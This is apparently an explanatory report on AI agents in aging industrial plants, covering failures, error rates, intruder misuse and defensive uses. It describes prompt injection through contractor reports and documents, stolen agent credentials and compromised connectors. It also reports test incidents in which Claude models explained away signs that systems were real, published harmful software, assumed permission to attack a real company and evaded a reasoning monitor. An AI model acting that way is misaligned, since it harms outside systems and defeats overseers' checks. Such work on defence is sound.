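| Job | Example | Level | Access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | Diablo Canyon | 4 and 5 | Reads | In use in 2025 |
| Predictive maintenance | Generator in the CISA and ASD's ACSC guidance | 3 | Reads and recommends | Fictional example |
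| Connecting agents to SCADA | Inductive Automation | 2 and 3 | Reads; could write if the owner allows it | Preview in February 2026 |
| Drafting controller programs | Siemens | 3 | Writes drafts for review | On sale since April 2026 |
| Finding faults | ControlRooms | 2 and 3 | Reads and recommends | Launched in September 2026 |
| Control room decisions | Honeywell at Ruwais | 2 | Recommends and decides | Live proof of concept |
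| Direct control | Yokogawa at Fadhili | 2 | Writes | In use, under evaluation in October 2025 |
| Direct control | ENEOS at Kawasaki | 2 | Writes | In regular use |

Few plants seem to have gone as far as the last two rows, and those systems each control one unit, not a whole site. Российская газета's *Компании ТЭК переходят к стадии промышленного внедрения ИИ-агентов* (2026) reports that the share of Russian energy organisations using AI has doubled in five years, from 29 to 58 percent, and that more than 300 projects are under way, but that the sector has not moved on to sites run entirely by algorithms. Even so, Robert Lee of Dragos argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor their plants. Dragos sells that monitoring, but the concern is reasonable, since an owner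 who can't see what happens on the plant network won't see an agent's mistakes there.

### Failures that need no intruder

A language model can give a false answer as fluently as a true one. Suppose a contractor asks a maintenance assistant how high the water in a tank can safely go. The assistant answers six metres because that is right for most tanks of that make, but this one is only five metres tall. An experienced operator would spot the mistake, but a contractor on their first day might type the number in. Even an assistant that can only read documents can therefore cause a tank to overfill if someone trusts its answer. Because of such errors, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

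Mistakes in a drafted program can stay hidden for longer. The new code might fill the tank correctly every day and fail only when the level sensor stops responding, which could be two years later. An agent that checks its own work will catch some errors, but if it has misunderstood how the plant works, its tests may repeat the misunderstanding.

A model can also become wrong without anyone changing it, which engineers call drift. If a model has learned from five years of data how much water a town uses overnight, its predictions will get worse when a new housing estate opens or the utility replaces a worn pump. No single day looks wrong, so staff may notice only when the tank runs low. Drift is probably worse in old plants, because their equipment wears and people repair it with whatever parts they can get, often without updating the records.

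Other changes are sudden, such as a flood, a frozen pipe or a loose sensor, and can produce readings unlike anything in the model's training data. Operators try to avoid dangerous conditions, so the data contains few examples of them. Yokogawa trained its controllers on a simulator of the plant, which lets engineers stage events they would never risk in a real one. But a simulator includes only what its builders know about. The company defines its autonomous AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent".

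Even a fairly accurate model can produce too many false alarms. If a model checks 500 pumps and valves once a day and wrongly reports a fault in 1 percent of the healthy ones, it will raise about five false alarms a day. If the plant has one real fault a month, operators will see about 150 false alarms for each true one and will soon learn to ignore the alarms. If they don't, they may keep stopping equipment that works. In its announcement, Honeywell reports that its system predicted alarms 5 to 10 minutes ahead on average in several pilots, which could be very valuable, but it does not report how many predictions were false.

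Agents that perform well create a different problem, because operators lose skills they don't use. Yokogawa rightly lists fewer manual interventions among the benefits at Fadhili, but they also give operators less practice. Honeywell presents its system as a way for less experienced staff to run a plant as a veteran would, now that many veterans are retiring. That may work well until the system fails and the plant needs staff who can run it without that help.

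Manual operation kept water flowing in several towns during the July attacks, so the ability to run a plant by hand is worth keeping, but it already seems scarce. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports a SANS survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours. Staff shortages or the design of modern equipment could explain that figure, so it doesn't show that AI has eroded the skill. But a plant that can't manage two days without its ordinary control system would probably also struggle if it lost an agent that had taken over more of the work.

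Finally, an agent can disrupt old equipment just by querying it, much as a network scan can. A SCADA server polls on a fixed schedule, but an agent chooses its own queries. A manager's vague question about energy use could lead it to contact every controller in the plant, then retry the slow ones that don't answer. In their generator example, CISA and ASD's ACSC cap data collection at 80 percent of the network's capacity. That cap protects the network, but a fragile device might fail at much lower traffic. An agent that uses the historian's copy of the data avoids this problem because it never contacts the devices.

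### Why a wrong setting can be hard to undo

An agent's mistakes can be harder to undo in a plant than on an office computer, where someone can usually restore a deleted file from a backup. If an agent overfills the tank, restoring the old set point stops the pump but doesn't put the water back. Correcting a setting also can't recall untreated water that has already reached people's homes, repair a burned-out motor or clear a chemical batch that has gone solid in its pipes. When Claude accidentally disabled the PLC in Forescout's laboratory, the mistake was expensive even though the PLC wasn't running a plant.

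CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators know about it. Switching everything off is not always safe, because some processes are most dangerous while they are stopping or starting. Engineers can also struggle to find out what went wrong, because they can't read a neural network's reasoning line by line as they can a PLC program's logic.

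Recovery also takes longer than in an office. SANS found in another survey that companies contained 55 percent of security incidents in industrial systems within 48 hours, but that nearly one in five took more than a month to fix. Staff had to check the state of each device and verify changes before they could safely restart. The survey covered security incidents, not AI errors, but staff would need to make much the same checks if an AI agent had changed the settings by mistake.

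Most mistakes will be far less serious. A tank that fills an hour early wastes a little electricity, and many processes have enough slack to absorb a bad decision. The owner's main concern is how often a bad decision causes harm.

### An illustrative error rate

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes a day, and 0.1 percent of them would cause harm. The expected number of harmful changes is

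200 × 0.001 = 0.2 a day, or one every five days.

An agent that is right 99.9 percent of the time would therefore harm the plant about 73 times a year. Now suppose that independent limits, such as a PLC that refuses any level above four metres, stop 95 percent of the harmful changes. What remains is

0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 a day, or one every hundred days.

This is twenty times better, but if the errors occur at random, the chance of at least one harmful change in a year is still about 97 percent. To get down to one harmful change in ten years, the owner would have to cut the rate about 36-fold, either by improving the agent, the limits or both, or by letting the agent make far fewer changes.

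This calculation depends above all on the assumption that the limits are equally likely to catch an error whatever its cause. Suppose instead that half of the harmful errors come from a level sensor that reads too low, and that the limits use the same sensor. The limits will miss all of those errors. They will still catch 95 percent of the others, but the plant will suffer a harmful change about every nine or ten days instead of every hundred. Even if only a tenth of the errors have this shared cause, the interval falls to about 34 days. A second sensor might therefore reduce harm more than a better agent would.

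Errors can also come in clusters. An average of one error every hundred days could mean one each season, or none for three years and then ten on the night a sensor freezes. The second pattern is harder to anticipate, and it is worse because ten wrong changes in a row can empty a reservoir that would have absorbed one.

The owner first has to find out whether the rate of harmful changes is as low as 0.1 percent. At 200 changes a day, a 15-day trial covers 3,000 changes. If none causes harm, the owner can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, but only for conditions like those in the trial. A trial run over 15 mild days in May, for example, reveals little about the rate in January.

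A plant can also limit an agent by having a person approve each change, but at 200 changes a day, one would need review about every seven minutes around the clock, and only one in a thousand would be harmful. Someone who has approved several hundred good changes in a row is unlikely to study the next one closely, particularly if it comes with a convincing explanation.

### Test agents that explained away the evidence

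An agent's explanations can be convincing even when they are wrong, as shown by an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026. It covered four incidents in which versions of Claude had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models' task was to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of information. Each model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connection open.

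Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their task recklessly. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

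The investigators reran parts of that test with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that the model could interpret the evidence, but that having a task to finish affected how it did so.

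Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack, partly because it could reach the company's systems from the test network. That assumption would be dangerous in a badly segmented plant, where an agent might be able to reach every controller.

These agents were told to attack something, not to do a job in a plant, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. In a simulated version of the most serious case, newer models still took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, down from about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

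Still, a plant could easily reproduce the basic mistake. Engineers test new software on a simulated process before they connect it to the real one, and sometimes they can reach both from the same workstation. Someone might tell an agent that it is working on the simulator when it is connected to the live PLC. Or an agent might be told only to read data but have a login that also lets it write. If the agent then explains away the signs that a real pump is responding, its instructions won't protect the pump.

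Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test systems had been isolated from the internet as intended. It also tried several monitors on the records, and those that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. But one that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. That monitor was not independent in the sense that the error-rate example requires, unlike the switch near the rim of the tank, which responds only to the water.

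The most important limits therefore have to work outside the agent: a read-only login, a PLC that rejects dangerous values, or a safety system with its own sensors. Yokogawa did something similar at Fadhili when it connected its AI to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied. The agent must also be unable to change these limits. An agent that can rewrite the PLC's program can remove the four-metre check, so a plant that gives an agent this access needs the separate switch even more.

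## How could an intruder misuse a plant's own AI agent?

In the error-rate example, nobody was trying to cause harm. An intruder who controls the agent can make every change harmful, and can wait for a night when the reservoir is low. The limits outside the agent then have to stop someone who may be looking for gaps in them.

### How far an agent resembles an employee

Six security agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that an intruder can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat", using its legitimate access while it appears to work normally. The comparison suits a plant's agent, which has a login, as a maintenance contractor does. It may read tank levels from the historian, drawings from the engineering workstation and work orders from the office, which few employees see together. Operators also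 come to trust the agent because it is usually right.

The agent may also give an intruder inside knowledge of the plant. Vitek Boden had such knowledge of Maroochy Shire's sewage system from a former job. An agent with access to 30 years of drawings and repair notes could tell an intruder within a minute how tall the tank is and which alarm would sound. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that collecting operating data in one place can help attackers achieve "a more targeted engineering impact".

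Unlike a bribed engineer, an agent has no employment history to check and no debts or grudges that might warn of a betrayal, and an intruder doesn't have to recruit it. Two hundred waterworks can run the same vendor's product, and whatever misleads one copy will probably mislead many of the others, whereas a bribed engineer usually works at one plant. Agents are also fast. One attacking model in Booz Allen's laboratory reached the control network within minutes, and a plant's own agent may already be connected to that network.

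An agent is in some ways easier to control than a senior engineer. Its owner can restrict it to a few commands, record everything it does and cancel its login at any time. But the six agencies caution that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that rules written for human staff don't always suit agents.

### Instructions in ordinary documents

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is supposed to read as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that nothing inside the model firmly separates the two. In SQL injection, an older attack, a database mistakes what someone types into a web form for a command. Engineers fixed it by keeping commands and data apart in the software. David C thinks there is a good chance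 prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix.

Suppose a contractor inspects the water tank and files a report, and an agent reads new reports every night to plan maintenance. The contractor's account can only submit reports. But if the agent treats text in a report as an instruction, whoever wrote the text (the contractor, or someone who has broken into the contractor's email) can use the agent's tools. With an agent that can only draft work orders, the writer can draft false ones, but if the agent can change the pump's set point, the writer may be able to change it too. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to everything the agent can use.

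The plant could contain this attack by limiting the agent's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. While the agent handles the contractor's report, it can do only what the contractor could. The rule works even if the text fools the model completely, as long as ordinary software enforces it. But it also makes the agent less useful, since the owner may have bought it to act on such reports.

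In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) of Purdue University gave five models industrial tasks, such as turning sensor logs and technicians' notes into maintenance work orders, and planted malicious instructions in either the documents or the request itself. The attacks succeeded in 65.1 percent of 3,000 trials. The rate was 57 percent when the instructions were in the documents, where an outsider is more likely to plant them.

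Attacks succeeded 10.7 percent of the time against a Claude Sonnet model and 84 to 90 percent against three small open-weight models. A plant can run a small model on site without an internet connection, which helps keep its networks segmented, but the small models in this test were by far the easiest to mislead. Newer small models may do better.

The Claude model has a weakness despite its low average. Instructions to replace true information with false information succeeded in 97 percent of the maintenance trials. If the researchers divided those trials evenly among the five models, the Claude model must have followed the instructions at least 85 percent of the time. Watson and colleagues suggest that such instructions work because they look like ordinary corrections. A model may therefore record a wrong number even if it reliably refuses to ignore its orders.

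This study used synthetic documents and models that controlled no equipment, so its results show how often false information reached a work order, not whether anyone would have acted on it. *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (veganmosfet, 2025), by an independent researcher, reports a smaller demonstration in which hidden text made an AI assistant act on a mock SCADA system against its user's intentions.

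### A stolen account

Agents prove their identity with secret keys or tokens. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that intruders can steal these when an organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or protects them badly. An intruder with a stolen key can send commands in the agent's name without going through the model, so training the model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't stop them.

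An intruder who has already broken into the office can use the agent's key to reach more systems, if the agent's account opens ones that an ordinary employee's doesn't. The key also makes the intruder harder to detect. Reading 400 tank levels at three in the morning would look suspicious from an engineer's account but normal from an agent that does it every night, so security software that has learned the agent's usual activity may raise no alarm.

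Restricting the agent's account would limit what an intruder could do with a stolen key. If the key works only from the agent's own computer and only for the few actions its job requires, an intruder can't use a copy elsewhere, and one who takes over the computer can use the key only for those actions.

This fails if the agent uses a person's account. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* points out that an AI tool on an engineer's computer can work with the permissions of whoever is logged in, and that employees may install such tools themselves to write reports or analyse logs. The plant then has software with insider access that its managers never approved. CISA recommends that logs record an AI system's actions under its own identity. Otherwise, when a set point changes, investigators may not be able to tell whether the engineer, the engineer's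 agent or an intruder changed it, much as nobody could establish what happened at Oldsmar.

### A compromised supplier or connector

Different companies may supply an agent's model, the agent itself, and the connectors that link it to a database, a mailbox or a SCADA server. An intruder who compromises any of these could gain some or all of the agent's access at every plant that uses the product, and could keep it after a plant changes its own passwords. Contractors that set up many waterworks' networks in the same way create a similar risk.

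The six agencies illustrate the risk with a hypothetical AI agent that handles purchasing. An intruder takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, which nobody guarded carefully because it seemed unimportant. The intruder then has the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate.

Two real cases from late 2026 show how outside software can influence an agent, although neither involved a plant. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes a software bundle that permanently altered the trusted instructions of OpenAI's coding agent, so that it inserted advertisements for another company's AI service. The security company Check Point found it. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, a major supplier, had been sending AI agents prompts that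 asked for local data and for their operating instructions. The company described this as a measure against abuse and said it would stop. An advertisement is harmless in a waterworks, but an intruder who altered an agent's instructions in the same way could change its advice about a pump.

A plant's owner can limit the harm a compromised supplier can do by giving it no connection into the plant. If the agent works on a copy of the plant's data sent outside the plant, the supplier can steal that copy or corrupt the agent's advice, but it can't reach a PLC. An agent that adjusts equipment needs a connection back to the plant, so the owner has to rely on limits in the controllers and the safety system.

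### Two approved connections, one unapproved path

The water company's firewall might have one approved rule that lets an agent read the mailbox where contractors send their reports, and another that lets the agent adjust the pumping schedule on the SCADA server. Each rule is reasonable on its own. The firewall would still block any attempt by a contractor's computer to connect to the SCADA server.

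The text of a contractor's email goes into the model, and the model's commands go to the SCADA server. The firewall checks which machines are connecting and allows both connections, but it cannot check whether a command originated in an email. Information from the least trusted part of the network can therefore influence the most sensitive part without anyone breaking a rule.

A server connected to both networks has always been a hazard, but an intruder normally had to take it over to exploit it. An intruder may be able to misuse an agent in the same position just by getting it to read a message. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of a common standard for connecting agents to tools, describes the general problem, in which text from a source that deserves little trust triggers an action on a system with high privileges.

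An audit can easily miss the risk posed by an agent's permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time isn't enough, because permissions that look harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. It also points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access. In a plant, an office agent that never touches a controller could still decide which vendors get remote access to maintain one.

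Using two agents, one for the office and one for the plant, is better only if the owner restricts what passes between them. If the office agent summarises emails for the plant agent, a malicious instruction in an email might survive in the summary. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes a simulation in which attacks on one robot's agent could lead other robots, which nobody had attacked, to take unwanted actions. Running each agent separately reduced the spread but did not eliminate it, because the agents shared a memory. A plant could make the handover much safer by passing only a single number, such as a proposed water level, and rejecting anything outside two to four metres. An intruder could still choose a bad number within that range, but couldn't send the plant agent a new task.

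A one-way gateway lets data leave the plant but removes the network path back in. CISA favours designs that push data out of the plant, so that the AI system is "not a persistent attack path into OT". The agent's advice can then reach the controls only if a person reads it and types in the change. That person is slower than a network connection but may notice an error, such as a level setpoint too high for a five-metre tank.

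### Reading, recommending and writing

The damage an intruder can do by any of these routes depends on what the agent has permission to do.

| Agent's access | What an intruder could do with it | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Steal drawings, control programs and operating records | The intruder needs another way to send commands |
| Recommending | Give false advice, leave out a warning or alter a draft program | An operator or engineer has to accept the result |
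| Write access | Change settings or programs directly | Limits in the controllers and an independent safety system |

Read-only access is by far the safest option for the agent. The agent's login itself has to be read-only, because injected text might override an instruction not to write. Even then, the information an intruder steals through the agent could save them months of preparation for a later attack by another route.

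An agent that makes recommendations can mislead by leaving something out. Watson and colleagues found that instructions to omit information succeeded in only 27 percent of maintenance trials, compared with 78 percent of quality-control trials. The lower rate for maintenance is reassuring, but successful omissions may be harder to catch than false numbers. An engineer who sees a strange water level in a work order can question it, but has nothing to question if the order doesn't mention that a pump is failing.

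If the agent has write access, the intruder doesn't need to persuade anyone. The PLC may accept an outsider's commands and then overwrite them, but a change made through the agent would last. Engineers normally give an agent write access to a setting that the PLC acts on, such as the upper limit for the tank.

The risk also depends on the kind of AI. The reinforcement-learning controllers at Fadhili take in sensor readings rather than documents, so prompt injection isn't a threat to them in the way it is to a language model. A stolen account or a compromised supplier could still put them at risk.

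### Would an intruder bother?

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to describe an intruder hijacking a plant's own AI agent. CISA lists prompt injection among the risks to OT but cites no incident, and the scenarios in the six agencies' guidance are invented and set in offices. The evidence that agents are vulnerable comes mainly from laboratories and office software. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to break agents.

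Judging by the record so far, intruders have easier options than misusing a plant's agent. The July attackers needed only exposed controllers, and Colonial Pipeline's intruders needed only a stolen password. The attackers in the August warning about Siemens controllers used their own AI and did not need the owner's. An intruder on the plant network also does not need an agent to control an old PLC that accepts commands from anyone who can connect to it. A utility with a pump controller on a public address should fix that before it works on prompt injection.

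The argument is weaker against account theft, because an agent's key is a kind of password. An intruder who is already stealing passwords may find that one belongs to an agent and opens more systems than the rest. NSA (2026) warns that agents with too many privileges "can amplify the impact of a single compromise". At Monterrey, the intruder's attempt on the plant failed because they could not guess the login for a server. If the utility had kept an agent in its office network with that login stored, the intruder could have looked for the login instead of guessing.

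The sceptical view also fits plants with weak defences better than those with strong ones. An owner can close the easy routes by taking the controllers off the internet, separating the networks and changing the passwords. Those steps don't restrict an agent with approved access, which may then be the easiest route left. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) accordingly treats attackers' use of AI and attacks on a company's own agents as separate risks that need different controls.

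The lack of known cases is also limited evidence that these agents are safe. Few plants seem to have given a language model write access, so intruders have had few such agents to hijack. If an intruder did misuse an agent's account, the logs might show only what looks like the agent's normal activity. The risk today is probably small for most plants, but it will grow as owners deploy more agents and give them more access.

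Owners still have time to limit that access. Website developers mostly failed to do the same with SQL injection. David C recalls that those attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on databases, and that it took a decade of break-ins to bring about safer defaults. A plant that builds an agent into its controls might keep it for 15 years, whereas a developer can rewrite a web page in a week.

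## How do AI agents help defend old plants?

Most defensive work is reading, so an owner can get much of the benefit of an AI agent without giving it any control over the plant. An agent can compare a new security warning with the equipment list, or today's network traffic with last month's, much faster than a utility's only engineer can. But someone still has to check the result and act on it, which is slow in an old plant.

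| Task | What the agent reads | What it produces | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing equipment | A copy of network traffic, old drawings | An inventory with doubtful entries marked | An engineer who can go and look |
| Ranking weaknesses | The inventory, published warnings, notes on the process | A repair list ordered by physical consequence | Process and maintenance engineers |
| Spotting unusual commands | Commands and sensor readings | Alerts | The operator on shift |
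| Investigating alerts | Logs, recorded traffic, suspicious files | An account of what probably happened | A security analyst and an operator |
| Rehearsing attacks | A written description of an attack | A repeatable attack on a copy of the plant | Security testers and the plant's engineers |
| Drafting recovery plans | Drawings, backups, security standards | Steps for restarting safely | Operators and safety engineers |

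### Listing equipment and ranking its weaknesses

Scanning an old network can disrupt it, so it is safer to build an inventory by recording the traffic that devices already send. Most PLCs show up within hours because the SCADA server polls them regularly. An agent can use the messages to work out what each device probably does, then compare the result with the plant's drawings. It will miss a device whose traffic never passes the recording point, such as a pump house controller on its own cellular modem.

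Dragos' *How Juneau's Water Utility Closed Its OT Blind Spots* describes how a better view of its network helped a small utility. Before it had monitoring, the utility responded to any anomaly by first working out whom to send to look. Dragos reports that uptime on critical systems rose from roughly 85 percent to 99.99 percent, or from about 55 days of downtime a year to less than an hour. This is a vendor's account of its own customer, and it does not attribute the improvement to AI. An improvement that large probably also involved repairs the utility made once it could see what was wrong.

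The next task is deciding what to fix first. Ordinary severity ratings describe a software flaw, but not what the software is connected to. A moderate flaw in the water tank's PLC may deserve attention before a severe one in a display that only shows the weather. In June 2026, Dragos launched EmberAI, an assistant that ranks threats by their effect on operations. SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026) reports that analysts can ask it about equipment, weaknesses and network activity in ordinary language, and that they still make the final decision. The description comes from Dragos and includes no measured results. Any such ranking also depends on the plant's records. The agent will rank the PLC's flaw too high if nobody has recorded that the tank has a separate switch near the rim, and too low if the drawings still show a switch that somebody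 removed in 2009.

AI may help most with rare equipment. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security says there might be only 12 of a given system in the world, too few for anybody to develop protection for it. He thinks AI agents now make developing that protection affordable. GuidePoint sells security services, so he has a commercial interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible. Lower costs would also help an attacker who wants to study one of those 12 systems.

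### Spotting unusual commands

Repetitive network traffic gives old plants one advantage in defence. The tank's PLC exchanges the same few messages with the same few machines all year, so a command from a new computer stands out. A normal-looking command from an approved machine, or a false sensor reading, is much harder to notice.

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States tested how well software can detect manipulated readings (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems*). They used data from a test loop that circulates molten sodium, as some reactors do, but has no nuclear core. They altered the data to imitate 12 kinds of attack at five levels of severity, and ran 243 experiments with four statistical and machine-learning detection methods, none of which was a language model.

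Each method's score was its AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen manipulated sample as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The best method averaged 0.785 and the other three between 0.58 and 0.64, so three of the four were not much better than guessing. For most kinds of attack, the more severe versions were hardly easier to detect. An agent that investigates alerts from detectors like these will spend much of its time on false ones and will get no alert for the attacks they miss.

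Blakely and colleagues also evaluated a program that checks readings against physical laws. For a water tank with straight sides, the law is simple:

floor area × rate of change in level = inflow − outflow

If the tank's floor measures 50 square metres, and 100 cubic metres of water flow in and 60 flow out each hour, the level must rise by 0.8 metres an hour. If the screen shows a steady three metres, at least one of the readings is wrong. An intruder who wants to hide an overfilling tank would have to falsify the level and the flows consistently, which is harder than freezing one number. The method also gives operators a reason for the warning that they can check. However, it needs flow meters that many old plants never installed, and a burst pipe can cause the same mismatch as a false reading, so an operator still has to find out which it is.

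### Investigating alerts: the CAI result

The most detailed public evidence on how AI agents investigate attacks comes from a 48-hour competition that Dragos ran in October 2025. Teams studied a fictional attack on an industrial company, using event logs, recorded network traffic and suspicious programs. The Spanish company Alias Robotics entered its own agent, CAI. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI solved 32 of 34 challenges and held first place between the seventh and eighth hours. Its operators paused it after 24 hours, and it finished sixth among more than 1,000 teams.

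*Another Record-Breaking Year*, from the organiser Dragos, lists 33 challenges and three teams that solved them all. The Alias Robotics paper includes one more challenge, which nobody solved. By either count, the top three teams solved one challenge that CAI could not.

The pause probably explains less of CAI's sixth-place finish than it seems to. Only one team had as many points when CAI stopped, but CAI had not scored since about the twentieth hour and had already failed, even with human help, at the one remaining challenge that other teams solved. Its developers also blame part of the result on the penalties for hints, because they had CAI take every one available. Dragos deducted at most one point per hint, so without the penalties CAI might have finished fourth, where two teams had practically the same score, but not in the top three.

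The paper emphasises CAI's speed. CAI scored its first 10,000 points at a rate 37 percent higher than the average for the five teams that finished above it, but that average includes a team that took 20 hours to reach that score and still came second overall. The fastest human team needed ten minutes longer than CAI. People also fetched the challenges, submitted CAI's answers and gave it occasional guidance. With this help, the agent seems to have worked about as fast as the best human teams in the first few hours. That is still impressive, since few waterworks could hire such a team.

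Almost half of CAI's points came from analysing digital evidence and recordings of industrial network traffic, which is close to what an investigator does after an alert. The main difference is that every challenge had an answer, so CAI never had to conclude that nothing was wrong, whereas most alerts in a plant turn out to be a loose cable or a contractor's laptop. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and add that mistakes in a contest have no consequences and that real attackers adapt.

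The result is more than a year old, and AISI's tests showed that AI models have improved a great deal since. Contest organisers have reacted in different ways. According to ACTION Institute's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026), a student competition in March introduced challenges about AI agents, while EPFL (2026), a Swiss technical university, barred language models from its contest. There still seems to be no public test of how well a current agent investigates alerts at a working plant.

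### Rehearsing attacks on a copy of the plant

A utility that reads about an attack elsewhere wants to know whether its own defences would stop it. Security specialists find out through adversary emulation, in which they rebuild the attack and run it against a copy of the system. They use a copy because an attack can damage equipment, as happened when Claude permanently disabled a controller in Forescout's laboratory. Rebuilding a complex attack by hand can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), from the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). A company that has spent that much has little incentive to share the details with others who might be attacked in the same way.

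PNNL built an agent called ALOHA, based on Claude, to rebuild attacks. A person types a description of an attack, and the agent works out the steps and runs them against the target in an isolated, offline environment. If a step fails, the agent tries to correct the error itself. Defenders then add protections and have the agent repeat the attack to test them.

In the summer of 2025, researchers used AI to reconstruct an attack of more than 100 steps on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, which PNNL operates for CISA. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives PNNL's estimate that the reconstruction took three hours instead of several weeks. PNNL's release describes the three hours as the time needed to defend against the attack, but the two accounts suggest that the figure covers rebuilding and running it. Changing a real plant's defences would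 take much longer.

The time saving is an estimate, because no human team rebuilt the same attack for comparison, but it is large enough to matter even if the estimate is well off. Neither PNNL nor Anthropic reports how many gaps the exercise found in the plant's defences or how many the researchers closed, which would be a better measure of its value. The exercise also covered only one simulated plant, and Loc Truong, who led the project, named testing on other types of system as an important next step. The model was Claude Sonnet 4, which much stronger models have since replaced, so a repeat today might go faster.

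In one run, a prepared tool failed and Claude found another way to reach the same objective. This adaptability helps find gaps, because a real intruder would also try something else. It helps less in checking whether a plant would have stopped a particular past attack, since the agent is no longer reproducing that attack exactly. Someone has to read the record of each run to know whether the agent kept to the original attack.

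Since then, the team has planned to use ALOHA to check whether a software patch removes a flaw. SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* also reports that Truong would love to make it open source, but that colleague Kristopher Willis was reluctant to promise this because of the approvals required. Open release would help utilities that can't pay for such tests, but the caution is reasonable because it would also give intruders a tool for turning a written description into a working attack.

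A small utility has the more basic problem of having no copy of its plant to rehearse on. It can rehearse on PNNL's simulated plant, but it will learn only about the parts the two plants share.

### Drafting recovery plans

Recovery planning is the least tested of the six tasks. *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems* (Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues) presents a system of agents built for a simulated fleet of small nuclear reactors. One agent has read-only access and looks for weaknesses. Another drafts recovery strategies based on industrial security standards. The agents communicate only through a supervising agent, ordinary software filters out unsafe commands, and people approve anything that would affect the reactors. The evaluation compared how deeply, quickly and cheaply different AI models reasoned, but did not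 test whether their plans would get a damaged plant running again.

For the water company, a draft might list which pumps to restart first, which saved program to load into each PLC and what to test before opening a valve. An agent could keep this list up to date as equipment changes, which people rarely find time to do. The danger is restoring a backup that the intruder had already altered. The group that replaced a PLC's program in the United States left the PLC doing its ordinary job, so the owner could easily have backed up the new program without noticing the change. An engineer therefore has to compare the backup with a version from before the break-in, if the plant has one.

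### Why old plants gain less than offices

Finding flaws faster helps mainly if someone can fix them sooner. Suppose an agent finds in one day a flaw that a person would have found in three weeks. An office that can install the patch the following night is exposed for two days instead of 22. A waterworks that has to wait six months for its next planned shutdown to install the patch is exposed for six months either way. Early discovery still helps the waterworks a little, because it can restrict who reaches the device in the meantime.

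Manufacturers, as well as shutdowns, can delay fixes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used CAI to find serious weaknesses in a manufacturer's internet-connected heating equipment, and told the manufacturer and the Spanish authorities in June 2025. More than 120 days later, the weaknesses were still there, though some could be fixed just by changing settings. Using an agent to find more flaws in that equipment would only add to the ones the manufacturer had left unfixed.

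Sparse records limit the other tasks. An agent can't investigate an event that no device recorded, and many old PLCs don't log who changed a setting. The agent may then produce a fluent account based on very little evidence, which is worse than answering "unknown". Sparse records would have hindered Oldsmar's investigators even with an AI agent.

The shortage of people is probably the hardest limit. More than 97 percent of public water systems in the United States serve fewer than 10,000 customers, and many have hardly any IT or security staff, according to Cyber Readiness Institute's *CPD Report Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*. Every task in the table ends with a person checking something. If that person also runs the pumps, reads the meters and answers the phone, they can't keep up with twenty alerts a day, even well-explained ones. An agent could dismiss the obvious false alarms itself,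 but then nobody would check the alerts it dismissed.

### Should a defending agent act on its own?

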